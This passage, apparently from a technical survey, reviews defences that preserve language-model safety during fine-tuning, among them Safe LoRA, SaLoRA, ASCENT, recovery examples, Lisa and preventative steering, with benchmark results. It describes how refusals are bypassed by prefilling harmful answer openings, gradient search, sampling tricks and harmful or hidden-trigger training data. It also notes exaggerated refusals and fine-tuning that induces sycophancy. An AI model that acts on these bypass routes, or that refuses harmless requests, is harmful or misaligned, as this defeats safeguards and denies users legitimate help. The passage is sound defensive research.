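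The mixed data is a better test because it contains a task to preserve. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA replaced only 7 updates, about 11% of the total, and halved the harmfulness score while lowering summary quality by less than one point. The repaired model was about as safe as one fine-tuned on the summaries alone, which had a harmfulness score of 1.27. On Llama-3, Safe LoRA had to replace updates in up to 35% of the layers, and SafeInstr left the model slightly safer than Safe LoRA did. On Gemma, Safe LoRA did better than the competing methods, but the model still answered nearly a third of harmful requests without refusing.

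On Alpaca, Safe LoRA did far better than SafeInstr and BEA, but those two methods had added only about ten examples to a dataset of 50,000. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that both need enough examples to work.

The right number of replacements also depends on the data. When the harmful share of the summarisation data rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%, Hsu and colleagues raised the number from 7 to 18 and then 34. Harmfulness stayed between 1.2 and 1.3, but reached 3.9 without the defence. A provider that does not know the harmful share would have to choose the number some other way, and replacing more updates generally lowers performance on the customer's task.

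### Better replacements for suspicious updates

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's similarity test but change what happens to an update that fails it. They fine-tune a second copy of the model on harmful requests with safe answers, then take a weighted average of the two updates:

merged update = α × customer's update + (1 − α) × safe update

For example, with α = 0.7, entries of 2 and −1 give 1.1. A provider can train the safe copy once and reuse it for every customer. Thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, and the method merged 28 to 34 updates per model.

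After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests in one safety test. Safe LoRA lowered this to 15.1% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%, while accuracy in mathematics stayed at about 78%. On Qwen-2-7B, the unsafe share was 25.3% without a defence, 22.3% with Safe LoRA and 8.2% with SafeMERGE. Some of SafeMERGE's advantage comes from its added safety training, since both merged models were safer than the original models before fine-tuning.

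The similarity test against V may help to find the matrices that need repair, even if multiplying by C is a poor way to repair them. When Djuhera and colleagues chose updates by straight-line distance instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell to 42.1% and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe. *CSULoRA* (2026) tries a gentler repair based on the same V, keeping the part of an update that fully agrees with the alignment directions and gradually weakening the rest.

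### Blocking directions during training

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, criticise Safe LoRA for depending on its settings and on access to an unaligned model. Their own method is a fine-tuning-stage defence that looks at activations instead of V. They run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions in each adapted layer's output. If the columns of U are these directions, a fixed matrix

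C = I − UUᵀ

removes them from whatever the LoRA addition contributes. For instance, if the first of two output numbers were the protected direction and the addition produced (2, 5), the layer would receive only (0, 5). The blocked directions are gone from the start, so training can adjust to their absence. It does need help, because with ordinary LoRA starting values, SaLoRA learned common-sense reasoning less well than LoRA. Its developers therefore choose starting values suited to the customer's task. The preparation takes about 0.12 hours, compared with about 3 hours for the training.

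In their tests, fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA of rank 16 made Llama-2-7B answer 23.7% of harmful requests unsafely. The rate was 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. On common-sense questions, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy and ordinary LoRA 59.2%. But the safety test used requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the protected directions. In tests described below, which used a different benchmark and a newer Llama model, SaLoRA did worse than Safe LoRA.

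*AsFT* (2025) adds a penalty during training that keeps updates close to the alignment direction. Its developers argue that safety holds only within a narrow region of weights, and report lower harmfulness and higher accuracy than other methods. An outside comparison in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) found much less favourable accuracy. With AsFT, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 5.3% of the time instead of 20.8%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.2% to 19.7%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 36.6%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 67.3% to 71.6%. The two drops suggest that staying close to V can prevent a model from learning its task.

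### The dispute over safety subspaces

All these methods assume that safety occupies directions that a defender can separate from those needed for other tasks. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They kept only the strongest directions of V, which gives a true subspace and avoids the problem with invertible matrices. They fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and confined each update to those directions.

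Confining a harmful update to the strongest alignment directions generally made it more harmful than confining it to random directions. On Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness score was 3.66 for the alignment directions and 3.56 for random ones. The difference is small, but if the alignment directions represented safety, as in Safe LoRA's explanation, their score should have been the lower one. Mathematics updates also worked better in the alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

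They also fine-tuned on mathematics data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, then removed the alignment directions from the result. This reduced mathematical ability along with harmfulness, so the removal was not specific to harm. When they compared whole updates, the harmful ones overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the alignment updates. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts also shared many of their main directions, which weakens the case for SaLoRA too.

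Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They used only harmful requests and safe answers to train models to refuse, and compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full-parameter refusal training | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
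| LoRA refusal training | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA gave almost the same protection with hardly any loss of ability. Mou and colleagues found that its safety update was largely at right angles to the main directions of the model's original weights, more so than updates for programming or finance. They take this as evidence that LoRA puts safety in a separate low-rank subspace.

The update's low rank is not evidence in itself, because LoRA allows only low-rank updates. The right angles are more informative, but they describe how a safety update relates to the earlier weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues studied how safety updates relate to later training on other tasks. A developer may well be able to add refusals without disturbing a model's abilities, even if a customer's later training disturbs the refusals. The second relation matters for a defence like Safe LoRA, and the evidence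 there is against a clean separation. That evidence does not rule out a separation good enough to be useful, since Safe LoRA made models safer in several tests with a modest loss in performance. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues also cover only linear subspaces and models of up to seven billion weights.

### Changing the coordinates

Kim and colleagues accept that safety is spread across many weights but suggest that a change of coordinates could concentrate it in fewer coefficients. Their method, *weight-space reparameterization* (WSR-Tune), published in October 2026, records the activations entering each layer as the model processes harmful requests paired with refusals. It finds the main directions of these activations, which form the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the layer's weights W as WU. It then measures how strongly each new coefficient affects the loss on safe answers,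 freezes the most sensitive tenth and trains the rest.

Suppose one row of weights is (3, 1) and the activations for harmful requests all point along (1, 1). The layer's response to these requests is proportional to 3 + 1 = 4. Because both weights affect this response, freezing only one would not protect safety. In the new coordinates, one coefficient represents the sum of the weights and the other their difference. If the sum is frozen, training can still change the difference, for example by moving the weights to (5, −1). The response to harmful requests is still 4, but the response to an input of (1, 0) has changed from 3 to 5, so the layer can still learn.

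Attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 20.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics and 6.9% of the time after fine-tuning with WSR-Tune, which also lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing the most important weights without changing coordinates gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%, so most of the safety gain in this test came from freezing. The new coordinates seemed to matter much more in another test, on a Llama-2-7B model that Kim and colleagues describe only as safety-tuned. Freezing a tenth of the weights in the original coordinates lowered attack success from 53.8% to 34.0%, and WSR-Tune lowered it to 14.7%.

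### Recalculating the safety direction

Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and WSR-Tune all fix their directions before the customer's training begins. In October 2026, Qi, Wang and colleagues proposed *ASCENT*, which recalculates them as the model changes. A separate judge model scores the model's answers to harmful requests, and ASCENT estimates how each weight affects this score. For every matrix, it keeps the few directions in which a change would most improve safety.

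ASCENT uses these directions in two ways. Every 16 steps, it moves the weights a short distance along them. In between, it checks each task update for movement in the opposite direction. Let c be the size of the movement along one safety direction and w that direction's relative importance. If c is positive or zero, the update helps safety or leaves it alone, and ASCENT keeps it. If c is negative, ASCENT shrinks it to

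c / (1 + λw²)

With λ = 10 and w = 0.8, a harmful movement of −3 becomes −3 / 7.4 = −0.41, while a movement of +3 stays the same. The method therefore accounts for the sign of a movement, which Safe LoRA ignores, and keeps helpful movements that SaLoRA would discard.

The developers chose the interval by comparing the safety directions at one point in training with those some steps later. Their similarity declined gradually but was still above 0.8 after 16 steps for all four models and four tasks tested. A fixed direction therefore becomes outdated, much as Patcher's attack vector does.

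The table shows how often harmful requests from JailbreakBench succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model's rate was 24.0%.

| Customer's task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 34.5% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 9.0% |
| News topics | 39.0% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 2.5% |
| School mathematics | 29.0% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 9.5% |
| Science questions | 31.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 5.5% |

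Safe LoRA undid between about a third and two thirds of the damage to safety, and SaLoRA undid less. ASCENT made the model much safer than it was before fine-tuning and had the best task scores, but it trains the model for safety throughout, while the other two only try to preserve existing safety. Recalibrating every 24 steps instead of every 16 raised attack success by about four points, but it is unclear how much of this came from older directions and how much from fewer safety updates. The main comparison also omits over-refusal, which is a risk when training repeatedly pushes a model towards answers that a judge considers safe.

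### Reading safety scores alongside capability

Comparisons like these depend on how long and how intensively the researchers trained each model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out that the original Safe LoRA and SaLoRA experiments differed in the matrices adapted, the settings, the test questions and the judges. They argue that researchers should choose settings by task performance, as a customer would, before comparing safety.

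They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, trying several settings for each, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives task accuracy, then the share of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked as unsafe. The results for both methods come from the settings with the highest accuracy.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, Safe LoRA | Qwen-3-8B, LoRA | Qwen-3-8B, Safe LoRA |
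|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.5%; 6.9% | 67.8%; 3.2% | 76.8%; 7.0% | 81.6%; 5.9% |
| Science with reasoning | 74.1%; 3.6% | 69.9%; 6.7% | 77.7%; 5.7% | 75.9%; 9.7% |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 85.6%; 6.5% | 85.6%; 5.2% | 91.0%; 35.8% | 91.8%; 18.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 90.8%; 7.8% | 90.7%; 10.0% | 91.3%; 7.1% | 90.9%; 8.2% |

Across all four models, Safe LoRA produced a higher share of unsafe responses than ordinary LoRA in 5 of 16 combinations and had lower accuracy in 11. Choosing the safest settings instead improved its safety scores, which would make it look better if only safety were reported, but could substantially reduce accuracy. With these settings, Llama-3.1's accuracy on mathematics fell to 49.7%, close to the 45.9% it had before fine-tuning.

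The unsafe shares on ARC were high because models trained to answer with a single letter often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Qwen-3-4B's unsafe share was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA, but much of this apparent gain in safety probably came from restoring the model's ability to write sentences. The classifier in the Vaccine experiments made the opposite mistake and rated one-word replies as harmless, so a loss of ability can raise or lower a safety score.

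Safety also depended on the length of training. It generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. By the fifth pass, the two eight-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. An experiment that stops after one pass may therefore test a defence against more damage than a customer would see after training for the best accuracy. The choice of safety test could also reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

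Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of a model's answers to the safety questions. They also suggest putting those questions in the format the customer's model has learned, and point to evidence that harmful requests phrased as multiple-choice questions can get past refusals. For a model trained on ARC, multiple-choice safety questions would test for a risk that open-ended questions cannot measure.

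## Protecting the first words of an answer: deeper alignment and constrained training

Safe LoRA and its successors target directions in a model's weights that are linked to safety, while other defences target the first words of its answer. A safety-trained model usually refuses in its first few *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that it writes one at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes little beyond these tokens, and they call this problem *shallow safety alignment*. They propose training the model to refuse later in an answer too, and stopping fine-tuning from changing the opening much.

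### Measuring the depth of safety training

The measurement needs harmful answers, which a safe model would not write. Qi and colleagues took the 330 requests in HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They then ran these answers through a safety-trained model and its base version. At each token they compared the two models' predictions using the *KL divergence*:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

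Here p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a possible next token, q is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the safety-trained model gives them 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 2.2. If the safety-trained model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, D is about 0.005.

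For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

In a second experiment, Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, and a model learns this pattern before any safety training. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few stock phrases more likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers in this test with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

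Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops at the first words of an answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning grades the model's own answers, and once these all open with a refusal, nothing penalises what would follow a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its first words, so the model learns little from the later tokens.

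The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001% but leaves the second at 90%, the model will almost never start such an answer, but it will probably finish one if somebody else supplies the first token.

### A common cause of jailbreaks and lost refusals

Several kinds of jailbreak work by getting the model to start its answer without refusing. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 42.1% of the time when an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when the attacker supplied 40. Gradient-search attacks typically look for text that makes the model likely to open by agreeing to the request, and sampling many answers under varied settings can produce such an opening by chance.

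Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of an answer more than later ones. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them changed the most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. A chat model assigns high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas an example in a summarisation dataset starts directly with the summary. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, which Qi and colleagues suggest disrupt the model's refusals as a side effect. Attack success rose to 22.1% after ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, and to only 25.5% after a full run of more than 600 steps.

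"Shallow" describes the model's behaviour better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written answers, inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and read the activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The model therefore seems to have the information it needs to refuse partway through an answer, but ordinary training does not connect that information to refusing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that attacks can succeed by changing the middle of an answer, so defending only the opening may not be enough.

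### Recovery examples

The first remedy is an alignment-stage defence. A *recovery example* consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then, abruptly, a refusal r. Qi and colleagues minimise

α × average of −log P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + (1 − α) × average of −log P(y′ | x′)

Half the time k is 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second average covers harmless requests x′ from Alpaca, paired with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that its ordinary behaviour changes little. With α at 0.2 and 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal, the training gave these results:

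| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gradient search, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Gradient search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The attacks in the first two rows closely resemble the training, so the other rows are better evidence of general protection. The comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the extra refusal training itself. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this test does not measure over-refusal.

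Recovery examples also protected against later fine-tuning, mostly when the data was harmless. After training on dialogue summaries, attack success was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After training on 100 harmful examples it was still 55.2%, compared with 88.9%.

More recent methods extend protection further into the answer in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average as standard direct preference optimisation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before committing to a decision. The effect of the training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that gives the decision. The defence therefore no longer depends on a stock opening, though an attacker might target the decision instead.

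### A loss that protects the first five tokens

The second remedy is a fine-tuning-stage defence. Let R be the probability that the model being trained gives to a token in the customer's data, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Qi and colleagues replace the ordinary loss at token t with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log R), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and add up the results over the whole answer. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

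weight = 2 / (1 + R^βₜ)

At the start, R is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it was originally, the weight shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster.

Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 2% to 8%, so R is 4. With βₜ = 0.1 the weight is 0.93, and training continues almost as usual. With βₜ = 0.5 the weight is 0.67, and with βₜ = 2 it is 2/17, or 0.12. When βₜ = 2, the remaining loss is only log(1 + 1/16), so making the token even likelier can reduce the loss by at most about 0.06. Under the ordinary loss, raising the probability to 100% would reduce the loss by another 2.5. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.5%, the weight at βₜ = 2 would be 1.88, and training would push the probability back up harder than usual.

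Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Because the weight starts at 1 whatever βₜ is, a few large early steps could break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. So they add a *warm-up*, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without each part. The last column compares task scores after ordinary training with those after constrained training with the warm-up.

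| Customer's data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | – |
| 100 examples of obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% | – |
| Hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 51.7% → 50.1% |
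| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 41.7% → 37.4% |

The constraint provides most of the protection against harmful examples and the hidden trigger. With the harmless summaries, the warm-up alone provides nearly all the protection and the constraint alone almost none. A provider with only honest customers might therefore get much of the benefit by starting training more gently, at no extra cost.

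Concentrating the constraint on the opening matters. With βₜ set to 0.1 throughout the answer, attack success after training on harmful examples was 86.2%. Setting it to 2 throughout reduced attack success to 0.5%, but accuracy in mathematics collapsed to 2.1%. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the constrained loss with the warm-up lowered attack success after harmful training from 81.6% to 1.9%, and task scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary training. Training on harmless data did little harm to that model even without the constraint.

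The constraint barely restricts changes after the fifth token, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to it might succeed. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens instead of fixed positions. It finds the 50 tokens on which a safety-trained model and its base version differ most in confidence when answering harmful requests, and constrains those tokens during fine-tuning.

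### Keeping safety data in the mix

A provider that controls training could also project the weight updates or intervene on the activations, but the simplest option is to keep training the model on examples of refusal. *SafeInstr* mixes these examples into the customer's data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to make initial instruction training safer. The paper added 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers to 20,000 ordinary instructions, then used the mixture to train LLaMA-7B, which had no refusals to preserve.

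Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's answers much less harmful. Even with 2,000, its scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than one point, but it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, such as how to kill weeds. A model trained to refuse harmful questions complied more often when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction, so a provider needs safety examples in the forms that users will write.

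*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) first tests plain alternation between training on safety data and training on the customer's data. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, giving each dataset the same number of steps lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 51.6% to 46.0%. Giving safety data only 100 steps in every 1,000, which takes less computation, lowered it only to 48.4%. Huang and colleagues blame drift, since a long stretch of training on one dataset moves the weights far from where training on the other left them.

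Lisa therefore adds a *proximal term* to each stage:

safety stage: minimise f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

customer stage: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here f is the loss on safety data and h is the loss on the customer's data. The safety stage starts from the weights wₜ and produces w̃ₜ₊₁, the starting point for the customer stage. With ρ = 1, moving a distance of 0.2 from the starting point adds 0.02 to the loss, and moving 0.4 adds 0.08. A theorem in the paper shows that, under certain assumptions, alternating between the two stages converges if ρ is large enough. The theorem concerns the combined loss and does not guarantee safe answers.

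The next table separates the parts of the method. It averages results on film reviews over five harmful shares, from 0% to 30%.

| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

Alternation alone did worse than simple mixing. The proximal term alone was the safest, about level with a model trained only on safety data (33.8%), because it kept the model from moving far. Most of Lisa's protection therefore seems to come from limiting how far the model moves, which also limits what the customer's model can learn. On school mathematics, Lisa lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8% and its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%, though Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. Lisa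 added 8.3% to training time and used about three gigabytes more memory.

Kim and colleagues retested both methods in the paper that introduced WSR-Tune. Each table cell gives the average success rate across plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy in mathematics. They used a harder mathematics test for the two Llama-3 models than for the others.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Lisa |
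|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8%; 41.2% | 13.6%; 38.4% | 10.0%; 14.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0%; 45.9% | 5.8%; 46.6% | 1.4%; 36.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7%; 21.5% | 8.2%; 22.3% | 6.8%; 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3%; 12.1% | 6.2%; 14.0% | 3.5%; 11.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6%; 67.3% | 6.7%; 67.7% | 4.2%; 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4%; 69.8% | 8.5%; 70.9% | 3.0%; 65.3% |

SafeInstr hardly affected accuracy but left Qwen and Gemma less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. Lisa was usually safer, but it reduced accuracy by more than half on two of the models. These success rates should be read with some caution, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer did not begin with a standard refusal phrase. This test checks only the part of the answer that shallow alignment changes, so it would count an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

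### Limiting the share of failures

SafeInstr and Lisa both try to keep the *average* loss on safety data low. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that a low average can hide bad failures. For each safety example, they measure how much fine-tuning has raised the loss on the safe answer.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.25 on eight of ten examples and rises by 3.0 on the other two, which makes the safe answer to those two about 20 times less likely. The average change is (−8 × 0.25 + 2 × 3.0) / 10 = 0.4. A provider that allows an average rise of 0.5 would accept this model, although the model has probably stopped refusing those two requests.

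A *chance constraint* limits the share of failures instead:

share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than τ ≤ α

With τ = 0.5 and α = 10%, the invented model fails because two examples in ten exceed the threshold. The rule does not limit how far the permitted 10% may exceed it.

Training can't use this share directly, because a count jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. If Δ is the rise in loss on an example, that example contributes

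max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ))

and the average contribution must not exceed α. Their settings are τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 5%. At these values the formula simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), so the method really requires the average of all the rises, with falls counted as zero, to stay below 0.005. This is stricter than the chance constraint and is still an average. But gains on easy examples can no longer cancel out losses on others, which was the problem in the invented case.

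At each step, the method checks whether the customer's update would break the limit. If it wouldn't, the update goes ahead unchanged. If it would, the method removes just enough of the update to stay within the limit. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit, the proposed update is (3, 1), and the constraint rises fastest in the direction (2, 0). The method subtracts (3, 0), so the model moves by (0, 1).

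The main tests used 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy. "Start" is the model after a round of safety training but before training on the customer's data.

| Model and task | Start | Ordinary | Lisa | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | 35.0%; 94.0% | 54.6%; 97.3% | 48.9%; 96.8% | 34.0%; 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, news topics | 35.0%; 89.0% | 54.5%; 89.0% | 51.0%; 90.0% | 34.0%; 92.7% |
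| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | 35.0%; 17.0% | 63.7%; 63.3% | 53.2%; 29.0% | 36.0%; 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, film reviews | 54.6%; 98.0% | 67.0%; 98.0% | 61.2%; 96.3% | 53.9%; 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, news topics | 54.6%; 85.5% | 67.2%; 90.3% | 61.0%; 90.5% | 53.6%; 90.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics | 54.6%; 25.0% | 68.1%; 30.0% | 62.2%; 51.7% | 54.8%; 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 78.6%; 83.0% | 91.0%; 99.5% | 88.7%; 99.8% | 77.6%; 98.5% |
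| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 78.6%; 85.0% | 91.5%; 98.0% | 89.9%; 92.5% | 78.5%; 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78.6%; 17.5% | 89.4%; 35.5% | 84.8%; 42.7% | 79.4%; 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harmful score within about a point of its starting value in all nine cases, but those starting values were poor. The round of safety training had raised the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%. The constraint also limited the gains from fine-tuning, most clearly in mathematics, where the constrained Qwen-3.5-4B scored 26.7%, slightly below its 28.0% before any of this training, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

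The comparison also puts Lisa at a disadvantage, because Entesari and Fazlyab ran it with ρ = 0.01. Lisa's developers normally use 1 and had found that 0.01 protected no better than plain alternation.

Entesari and Fazlyab also tested whether the loss on safety examples is a good stand-in for harm. They applied their constraint to a Qwen-3.5-4B that had gone through Antibody's safety training and had a harmful score of 20.4%. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the score rose to 37.8% with their constraint and 27.3% with Antibody's own fine-tuning method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, their constraint gave a lower harmful score than Antibody's method (34.7% against 51.9%) but also lower accuracy (19.8% against 38.3%). They conclude that the loss does not fully capture the safety that Antibody adds, though they had not retuned τ for the new starting model.

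To use the method, a provider has to control the customer's training and have a set of safety examples. The experiments used 5,000. The limit covers only the kinds of request in that set. Each step also needs a second pass through the model on safety data, which raised the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds on Qwen-3.5-4B. The provider checks the limit on only ten safety examples at a time, so a step can break it for other examples without the provider noticing.

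## Preventative steering: supplying the unwanted trait during training

The defences described so far mostly protect a model's refusals, but fine-tuning can also change its character. A customer's data may teach a model to flatter users or make up facts, even if the customer wanted neither. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to such traits. They also proposed *preventative steering*, which pushes the model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops once training ends. If the push already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the data.

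Preventative steering defends against unintended changes to a model's character during fine-tuning. It was not designed to stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can train without it. It also covers only the traits that the provider anticipated.

### Extracting a trait vector

To find the vector for a trait such as evil, researchers have the model answer questions under two kinds of prompt, one telling it to show the trait and the other telling it not to. Another model discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then average a layer's activations over each set of answers and subtract:

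v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

If the two averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the *persona vector* v would be (4, 0). Adding v to the activations tends to bring out the trait, and subtracting v tends to suppress it. These directions form early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from unfinished versions of two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B, and found that most of them could steer the finished chat models. The main exception was the evil trait in Apertus, where vectors from the earlier versions had almost no effect.

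### A one-dimensional example

During fine-tuning, preventative steering replaces a layer's activation h with h + εv, where ε sets the strength. Suppose only one number in the activation matters, v is 4, and the model's own activation is 1. The customer's data expresses the trait, so the model predicts the data best when the activation is 5. Let the loss be ½(activation − 5)².

| ε | Activation at the start of training | Slope of the loss | Model's own activation after training |
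|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

Without steering, training raises the model's own activation from 1 to 5, and the model acquires the trait. At ε = 1, the vector supplies the whole difference, so the slope is zero and the weights don't change. Removing the vector then returns the activation to 1. At ε = 1.5, the vector supplies more than the difference, so training lowers the model's own activation below 1, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

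### Trait scores and general knowledge

The original experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The training data included flawed medical advice and answers written to show a trait. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. Preventative steering suppressed the traits and largely preserved accuracy on MMLU.

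The obvious alternative is *inference-time steering*, which subtracts the vector whenever the finished model writes an answer. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off. Learning unfamiliar facts made the model more willing to invent things. Both kinds of steering could bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20, but at different costs:

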